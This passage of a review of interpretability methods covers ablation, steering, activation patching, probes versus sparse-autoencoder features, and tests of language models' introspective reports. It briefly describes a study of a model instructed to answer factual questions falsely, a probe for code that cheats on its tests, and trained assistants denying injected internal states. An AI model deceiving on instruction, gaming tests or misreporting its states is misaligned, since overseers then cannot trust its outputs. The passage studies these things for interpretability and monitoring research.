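Ablating only the SAE feature that fires on true statements would still move "Paris is in France" to (0, 0) but would leave "Paris is in Canada" at (−1.6, −1.2), so later layers could still distinguish the two statements.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction d, so h′ = h + αd. With α = 4, "Paris is in Canada" moves to (1.6, 1.2), where "Paris is in France" was.

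Swapping, also called activation patching, uses a second input to set how far to move the activations along d. The new activations are h′ = h + (q − p)d, where p is the original input's position along d and q is the second input's. If the original input is "Paris is in Canada", at −2 along the truth direction, and the second is "Toronto is in Canada", at 2, the swap adds 4 and gives the same result as the steering example. Copying all the activations from the second input would also have replaced Paris with Toronto.

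If ablation changes an answer, the answer depended on something the researcher removed. If it changes nothing, the model may not use the feature, or something else may have taken over its role. Steering shows that a direction can push the output a certain way, just as microstimulation shows what a site in the brain can do, but neither shows that this happens in ordinary use. A successful swap shows that the difference between two real inputs along one direction is enough to change the output from one answer to the other. All three methods need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because almost any large enough disturbance will alter the output.

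### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed early on that a property can be easy to decode without the output depending on it. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They removed a property from its last layer by training a linear probe and deleting the directions the probe used, then repeated this on what was left until a new probe was at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still produced the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

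| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

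A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet BERT did slightly better without this information. But removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for the random control. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that losing this particular information had caused the drop.

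They also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the table is weak evidence for this. BERT has only 768 dimensions at each layer, so removing 738 directions removes nearly all of the representation, and the random control did almost as much harm.

The result for phrases comes from a test in which BERT's input included the word it had to produce. When the word was hidden, removing phrase starts did reduce accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 for the control. Removing them from some of the middle layers had a larger effect than removing them from the last. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last, so a failed ablation is evidence only about the part of the network where it was done.

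### The features a probe reads and the features a model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single truth probe, developed by Bürger and colleagues. They told Gemma-2-9B to assess factual statements incorrectly and to answer only "True" or "False". They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to decompose the activations at layer 20.

One ranking ordered the features by the alignment between each feature's direction and the probe's, which indicates how strongly the probe would respond if the feature fired. The other ordered them by how much a tiny change in each feature's activity would change the model's margin, which is the score it gives "True" minus the score it gives "False" before converting them to probabilities. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this was more than the two to three expected by chance.

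Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three equal-sized sets of features: some near the top of both rankings (shared features), some that ranked high only for the probe, and some chosen at random. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. Removing probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing shared features did, but flipped fewer answers.

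The 27 per cent depends on how many features are removed. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 per cent of answers, removing 96 flipped 31 per cent, and removing all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed answers the other way. The difference between shared and probe-only features was also much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features still flipped more answers, 12.2 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent, a difference of about 30 statements in 800.

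A further comparison used 16 features in each set:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row were selected using both their direction and how strongly they fire. Removing them flipped more answers than removing the shared features, and almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent. So the model's answers depend on the direction the probe found, but the features most closely aligned with that direction are not necessarily the ones responsible.

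### Why the answers did not become correct

In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards answering "False", whether or not the statement is true.

The counts exaggerate this tendency, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and had few "False" answers to change. If both kinds of answer had flipped at the same rate, about 80 would have changed to "False" and 10 to "True". The model's average margin in favour of "True" is better evidence of a shift towards "False". It fell from 2.28 to 0.10 when 96 shared features were removed. The shift may also depend on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In another sample, 44 answers to affirmative statements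 changed to "False" and none to "True", compared with 17 and 7 for negated statements.

Changing an answer from "True" to "False" corrects it if the statement is false and makes it wrong if the statement is true. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so about 74 of the 90 flips made a correct answer wrong and about 16 corrected a wrong one. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the ablation made it more obedient. It did not recover the honest answers that one might expect from removing a "deception feature".

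The study covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. Its method also requires the SAE to preserve the signal the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, for detecting programs that cheat on their tests, the SAE's reconstruction retained only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Ablating SAE features then had almost no effect on the probe's output on the real activations, so it could not have been a meaningful test of the probe.

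### Removing too little or too much

An ablation is only informative if it removes the property and leaves the rest intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with additional probes, trained on separate data. Completeness is how close the altered activations come to the intended state. The other measure is how little a property that should stay the same has changed. (They call it selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

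If a researcher removes the information that a noun is singular, the additional probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it still gives singular 0.8, it is 0.3 away from that goal. The largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". They tried to change whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural without affecting the same information about "keys". The results for the last layer include:

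| Method | Completeness | Other property preserved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the property (as in amnesic probing) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Reverse the property along the same kind of direction | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Reverse it with a nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it is low if either one is. Removal left much of the property in place, so a finding that removing the property has no effect on the output may only mean that the removal was incomplete. The nonlinear method changed the property, but its side effects were so large that a change in the output could easily have another cause. This method worked better in earlier layers, but no method was reliable in every layer.

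The score for removal may also be low because the additional probes are unreliable on activations that don't encode whether the noun is singular or plural. An English noun in such a sentence is always one or the other, so no sentence produces these activations, and the probes were not trained on them. Replacing "singular" with "plural" avoids the problem because "The boys with the keys" is an ordinary phrase.

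### States that the network never produces

Later layers may also respond strangely to activations that no ordinary text produces. On the toy plane, steering "Paris is in Canada" with α = 10 gives it a truth reading of 8, although real statements only reach 2. The answer might change because the model now treats the statement as true, or because the extreme value activates another part of the network.

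*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour after an intervention. Unusual activations are harmless if what is unusual about them doesn't affect later computation. They become a problem when they activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer, because the experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

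### The dispute over inactive pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping can also work through a hidden pathway, even though it seems safer than strong steering because the inserted value comes from a real input. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

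For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Swapping in the third unit's value from an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Suppose a researcher instead swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap splits that difference equally between the first two units. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. Judged by the output, this direction is as good as the third unit, although it works by giving the second unit a value it never otherwise has.

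Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as intended. The direction was supposed to carry the order of the two names. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. Above 100 per cent, the wrong name is ahead on average.

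| What they swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside one feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation. If the feature is genuine, removing this part should make little difference. Removing it had little impact on the swap's effect in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward swap depended on a normally inactive pathway.

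In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects genuine features. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this new direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues' calculation, however, leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the formula for swapping requires, gives an output of 5. But the direction through the inactive unit also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the toy example does not support the test, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues say that the roles of the three units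 depend partly on how one describes the network, and they base their argument on real models, where the roles belong to separate components.

Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2 per cent of the answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components may contribute to the same decision, so a component whose swap removes almost half of the lead is important even if swapping it alone rarely changes the answer. This is reasonable, but it means the result is a partial effect, not a clear case of a model giving the intended answer for the wrong reason.

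### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens. If researchers divide activations into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

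In the copying network, swapping the third unit raises the output by 4, and so does swapping along the direction through the inactive unit. Swapping along the remaining direction, which is at right angles to both, lowers the output by 4. These three changes add up exactly to the increase of 4 that comes from replacing all three units.

A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a part represents the property more cleanly, since it may only reflect training that rewarded larger effects. On film reviews, a direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained with DAS on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, and changed nothing else, most of the excess disappeared. A fair report of a trained direction should include the effect of swapping the whole state at the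 same place.

### How often hidden pathways matter

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether trained swaps exploit hidden pathways by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successful swaps relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but up to 76 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

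Checking whether the altered activations resemble normal ones did not work as a safeguard. In the pronoun task, successful swaps that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine swaps were, by two standard measures of distance. Penalising unusual activity in later layers during training was more effective. In GPT-2, it cut the pathways' share of successes from nearly all to less than 5 per cent.

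The models without planted pathways were less worrying. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. But the same check caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. And in Qwen2.5, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the main directions, about 30 per cent of its successes with verbs depended on unusual activity.

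Makelov and colleagues were therefore right that training can find pathways the model does not normally use. The evidence does not show that this is common in unmodified models, and the detection methods are not good enough to rule it out.

### Backup components

Hidden pathways can make a feature look more important than it is, while backup components can make it look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when one part of a language model is removed, later parts can become active and compensate for the loss.

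Suppose a feature normally adds 3 to the right answer's lead. When a researcher ablates it, a backup that usually adds nothing adds 2.5. The lead falls by only 0.5, so the feature looks almost irrelevant even though it normally adds the full 3. The researcher can reveal its role by holding the backup at its usual value during the ablation, or by ablating both.

Later layers can also reconstruct the lost information from other clues. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, as long as BERT could see the word. Removal at the last layer would probably have been much harder to compensate for, since only the output step follows it.

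### Steering with probes, autoencoders and simpler methods

Researchers also change features to control what a model writes, which provides a practical test of a feature's label. If the label "legal text" is right, adding that feature should make the model write more like a lawyer. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that even simple baselines steered models better than SAE features did.

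Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understated how well SAEs can steer. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Poor steering may therefore be due to a badly chosen or labelled feature rather than the lack of a suitable one in the SAE. However, a supervised procedure needs labelled data, which SAEs otherwise do not require.

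Other comparisons also favour supervision. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makelov, Lange and Nanda in which SAEs trained without labels could give weaker control than features learned with labels. Mendozza and Søgaard successfully steered along truth probes, which fits this pattern. But these studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show how probes and well-chosen SAE features would compare on the same test.

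A good probe direction is not always a good steering direction. Suppose the first of two activations depends on both truth and the city, and the second depends only on the city:

| Statement | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| True, about Paris | (1, 0) | 1 |
| False, about Paris | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| True, about Toronto | (4, 3) | 1 |
| False, about Toronto | (2, 3) | −1 |

A probe that subtracts the second number from the first is always right. Steering the false statement about Paris along the probe's weights, (1, −1), moves it to (0, −1). The probe's output is now 1, or "true", but the activations match no statement in the table. Adding the average difference between true and false statements, (2, 0), moves the false statement to where the true one is. The direction that best separates two groups may therefore include corrections for other properties, and steering along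 it changes those properties too.

### What a successful change leaves open

Even if an intervention is complete, has no side effects and uses only normal pathways, it can still support the wrong label for a feature. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed might represent the truth of the statement or only make the model more inclined to write "True". Either would explain why removing them led to more "False" answers.

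Changing the question could separate these explanations. A model should answer "no" to "Is it false that Paris is in France?" If an ablation removes its judgement that Paris is in France, the answer should move towards "yes". If the ablation removes a general tendency to affirm, the answer should move further towards "no". Ablating a feature tied to the word "True" might not affect the answer.

Checking consequences that the researcher did not train for is useful for the same reason. If steering changes a model's answer about Australia's capital from Sydney to Canberra, the model should also direct someone who wants to visit parliament to Canberra. If only its answer about the capital changes, the feature may control that answer without representing the fact. If turning down a "confidence" feature lowers the percentage that the model states but does not make it look up more answers, the feature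 may control only how the model describes its confidence. Testing where the feature fires is still necessary, because adding a feature could produce convincing legal prose even if the feature is inactive on most legal text.

How much an unusual pathway matters depends on the claim. Liu and Chen point out that it may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour. For example, an engineer who wants a more polite chatbot may not care whether the direction represents politeness. But someone who plans to monitor the same direction for rudeness needs to know, because the monitor depends on what makes the feature fire in ordinary use.

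## Testing against the model's own reports

In perception research, the easiest way to find out what people see is to ask them. Researchers have several reasons to take the answers seriously. People have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning they know about them in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know about without observing yourself but others have to infer from your expression or words. An experimenter who controls the stimulus can also check that a person's reports usually match it, which is a reason to trust that person's reports about an ambiguous stimulus. Finally, experimenter and subject have the same kind of brain, and both learned words such as "red" and "sad" while seeing and feeling things themselves.

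Human testimony is still imperfect. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites studies in which the wording of a question changed people's answers, and others in which reporting an emotion changed the emotional response.

The argument from a shared brain and a shared way of learning words fails for a language model. The model learned to talk about inner states by predicting text in which humans describe theirs, so it can write a convincing account of sadness whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this text a playbook for acting like an introspective agent. Further training shapes what the model says about itself, so if a company trains it to deny having feelings, its denials are evidence about the training and not about its states. We also cannot assume that the model has privileged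 access to its states, so we have to test for it.

### A probe and a rating that vouch for each other

The obvious way to test a probe for happiness is to ask the model how happy it is and compare its answers with the probe's readings. But the answers need checking too, and the obvious way to check them is to compare them with the probe.

Agreement between the probe and the model's ratings does not remove this circularity. The probe might detect only cheerful words, while the model might rate itself by guessing how someone in such a conversation would feel. Both scores would be high when the model helped plan a wedding and low when it helped write a letter of condolence, even if neither measured a state of the model. If the scores disagreed, the researcher would not know which was wrong.

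A researcher can avoid circular reasoning by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes accordingly. The researcher can also compare the model's reports with the guesses of another model that has read the same text, and check whether asking the question alters the state.

### What happens when the model rates its mood

Martorell and Bianchi studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. For each model, the researchers built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from the difference in activations between replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad.

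Martorell and Bianchi first tested the probes without using any ratings. They steered the models up and down along each probe's direction and had an outside model judge which of two replies expressed the state more strongly, such as which sounded happier. It chose the expected reply 63 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the state. The probes also gave higher readings to replies written under an instruction to express the state, significantly so in 31 of 32 combinations of model and state. These tests show that the probes follow the mood a reply expresses. Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure only this, but they argue that a self-report is a poor measure if it does not match even the mood of the model's last reply.

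After each reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer from the conversation. They calculated the rating from the probabilities the model gave to the ten digits. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8 make a rating of 7.1. They compared the ratings with probe readings from three places:

| Place of the probe reading | Association with the rating (range over the four states) |
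|---|---|
| The reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| The start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| The start of the next reply, if the user continued normally | −0.02 to 0.04 |

An association of 0.11 means that the rating rises by 0.11 standard deviations when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation. The ratings were therefore only weakly related to the mood of the preceding reply. For three of the four states, ratings rose over the ten turns while probe readings fell.

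The third row is a control for the effect of asking. It uses the same position in the model's message as the second row and differs only in the preceding user message. After the rating question, the probe reading differed from this control by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about the state changes it.

However, a question about the length of the previous reply moved the readings just as far, and such a question seems unlikely to change a model's mood that much. The change may be due mainly to the format, because the probes were trained on averages over whole replies, which are very different from a single token just before a one-digit answer. The closer match in the second row may also be misleading. The activations there produce the digit, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may be reading the rating itself. Whichever explanation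 is right, the rating is not a good measure of what the probe read before the question.

Steering gave clearer evidence that the ratings depend on the network's internal states. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, and the average difference between steering down and steering up was 0.9 to 2.1 points. In the two smallest LLaMA models, four of the eight effects were larger than the effect of any of the 20 random control directions.

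But the ratings were not specific to the state in the question. A rating was most closely associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. On average, though, ratings were slightly more associated with their own probes than expected by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.10 with the wellbeing probe and 0.77 with the interest probe. Ratings from larger models were no more specific.

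The models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38), almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), which is the model itself described in the third person. Perhaps the models were rating the mood of the conversation, which any reader could do.

### Does the model know more than an outside reader?

If a model has privileged access to one of its states, it should describe that state better than another model that has only the text. One test of this used temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks unlikely words. Aoki and colleagues describe an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model correctly reported its temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the reports followed the style of the sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked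 for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. Another model could guess the temperature from the same text just as accurately.

A comparison by Binder and colleagues was more favourable. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But the first model could have worked out what it would do in each situation without observing any of its own states.

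Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test that covers control of an internal state as well as reports about it. They adapted it from neurofeedback, in which people see a circle that grows when their brain activity matches a certain pattern. People can learn to enlarge the circle without knowing the pattern.

Ji-An and colleagues had already tried neurofeedback on language models and reported that the models could control their activations. They showed a model sentences with labels from a probe and asked it to write a sentence that would get a given label. Aoki and colleagues object that this task does not require access to activations. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences about harming them are labelled 0, any reader can tell from the examples what to write.

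In their own version, the model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100, which it tries to increase, but the prompt does not explain how the score is calculated. A probe reads the activations and gives a probability p that the sentence is positive. The score is 100p in some sessions, 100 − 100p in others, and random in a third group. If p is 0.62, the score is 62 in the first kind of session and 38 in the second. A model that could control its activations would raise p in the first kind and lower it in the second, although the sentence stays the same.

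Aoki and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters at five layers each. They used probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, with about 250 fixed sentences for each. Half of the 120 tests compared probe readings at the end of the sessions, and the other half compared the model's own classifications of the sentence. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 tests, but it was always small (less than 0.5 on standard measures of effect size) and inconsistent across concepts and models. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 significant results and truth for 8, and Qwen3-8B produced 19. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably control their activations.

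Chance alone would not produce 45 significant results, since the analysis corrected for the number of tests. But the results may have a simpler cause than control. In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, readings drifted upwards even when the scores were random. This drift makes scores rise in the first kind of session and fall in the second. High scores are a form of praise, and a long run of praise or criticism might also make the activations more positive or negative. The sessions with random scores do not rule out this effect.

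The negative result also has limits. Success in this task would be evidence of privileged access, but Aoki and colleagues point out that failure does not show that a model lacks it. For example, a person may know they are hungry without being able to make the hunger go away.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also create a state that an outside reader could not infer from the prompt by adding it directly to the model's activations. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in experiments first published in 2025. For each of 50 words, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials,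 he added the direction for one concept to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This influence must not pass through text the model has already written, because the model could then learn about its state by reading its own words. Lastly, the model must register the state in some way before putting it into words. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating units that make it say "love". It might answer "I am thinking about love" simply because the word has become likely. Lindsey therefore asked first whether there was an injected thought at all, since answering "yes" takes more than an increased tendency to say "love".

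At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate was probably below 3 per cent. The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no", which suggests that they did not simply make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything.

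In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought, then mentioned that the ocean was calm. The concept had influenced the model's words, but the model did not report it. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

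### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The table gives the best layer for each measure and leaves out incoherent replies:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected injections much more often than they identified them. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without having access to what it is. On this view, the models sometimes answer correctly because injecting a concept makes them more likely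 to say the word for that concept.

They found further evidence that detection and naming have separate mechanisms by changing the model's reply to the initial instructions from "Ok." to the word for the concept, such as "Bread." This hint raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and the detection rate by up to 11.4 points. With a single mechanism, the hint should probably have affected both equally.

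Their other controls also cast some doubt on detection. At many layers, an injection made the models say "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought. The effect seems to be real at layers where this did not happen, but even at one of those settings, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29 per cent of its coherent replies. It also said "yes" 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injected thoughts at a higher rate than either of these, but some of those detections may come from a general readiness to accept strange suggestions.

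These results affect how far a model's reports can be used to check a feature's label. Suppose a researcher injects a feature labelled "sadness" and the model reports detecting something. This is evidence that the injection had an effect, but almost any concept might have produced the same report. If the model outputs "sadness", the feature may only make that word more likely.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Introspection* that models can also identify which concept was injected. They injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped injecting them before asking about them, so the model could detect the injection only from its stored computations for the earlier text. They then gave it a list of nine concepts and examined which one it favoured in a late layer. With the prompt that worked best, it identified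 "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made some concepts more probable, so that the model would favour them without recognising anything, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of the model answering "yes" to the question about injections only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Injections had almost no effect on factual questions with clear answers, but they shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In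 some conditions this shift was larger than the one for the question about injections, so part of the effect may be a tendency to say "yes" when unsure.

The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Accurate reports from one model therefore don't guarantee accurate reports from another, or even from the same model with a different prompt.

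### How training changes the reports

A model may also register an injection internally and still output a denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if they came from the final layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent in some late layers of the Qwen model, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

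*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) links such denials to training. It compares three versions of Gemma 3 27B. The first has learned only to predict text, and the second has also had training as an assistant. The third is the assistant without the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests:

| Version | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
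| Text prediction only | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

If half of the trials contain an injection, a "yes" from the first version is right about half the time, so it gives no information. A "yes" from the assistant is almost always right, but the assistant misses about nine injections in ten. With the refusal direction removed, it detects most of the injections it had missed, and about 90 per cent of its "yes" answers are still correct. The unmodified assistant's "no" is therefore very weak evidence that nothing was injected. The assistant may have learned to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse.

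The developers of a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, published a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can test when its reports become informative. After training on example answers, the model said "yes" 11.5 points less often with an injection than without one. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, it said "yes" 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one. Training on any one of the subject areas in these pairs produced some improvement, so the ability does not seem to come from examples of introspection.

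*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes how detection works in Gemma. Some features soon after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise push the model towards answering "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detection and naming are separate. A model's report can therefore depend causally on its internal state, as Lindsey requires, and still be uninformative about the content of that state.

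### Which states a model can put into words

A model can report a state only if the state can influence its words in the right way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that can do this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens finds a direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change in the activations at that layer would affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts. The average is J = E[∂h_final/∂h], and multiplying it by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives the direction for each token. Averaging over many texts identifies what the model could output in a suitable context, rather than what it is about to output in one particular text.

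In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activity along the "Soccer" direction with equal activity along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

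They then split concept directions like Lindsey's into the best approximation they could build from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The approximation typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet when they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the approximation succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. If they also kept the relevant lens directions at their normal values, the remainder had no effect on the answer.

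The first part unsurprisingly has more influence on words, since the lens selects directions that have this influence. The scaling also increased its effect. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has only about a quarter of the original length, so making the two parts equal in length enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the other. More interestingly, the rest of the representation, which is over 90 per cent of it, had almost no influence on what the model reported.

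A model can also use a property without representing it in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. Its predictions matched the tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens readings. When they asked the model about the time of the events before giving it the same passage, "past" did appear as it read. The question had changed how the model represented the text, making the answer available.

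A mismatch between a feature and the model's report is not enough to reject the feature's label, because the feature may carry information that the model uses but cannot report. Similarly, a person's visual cortex can carry information about the tilt of a grating when the person cannot name the tilt. A match may also mislead if the question itself caused the model to represent the property. The lens cannot yet show which properties are reportable, because it covers only single-token concepts and may miss others.

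### Translating activations into text

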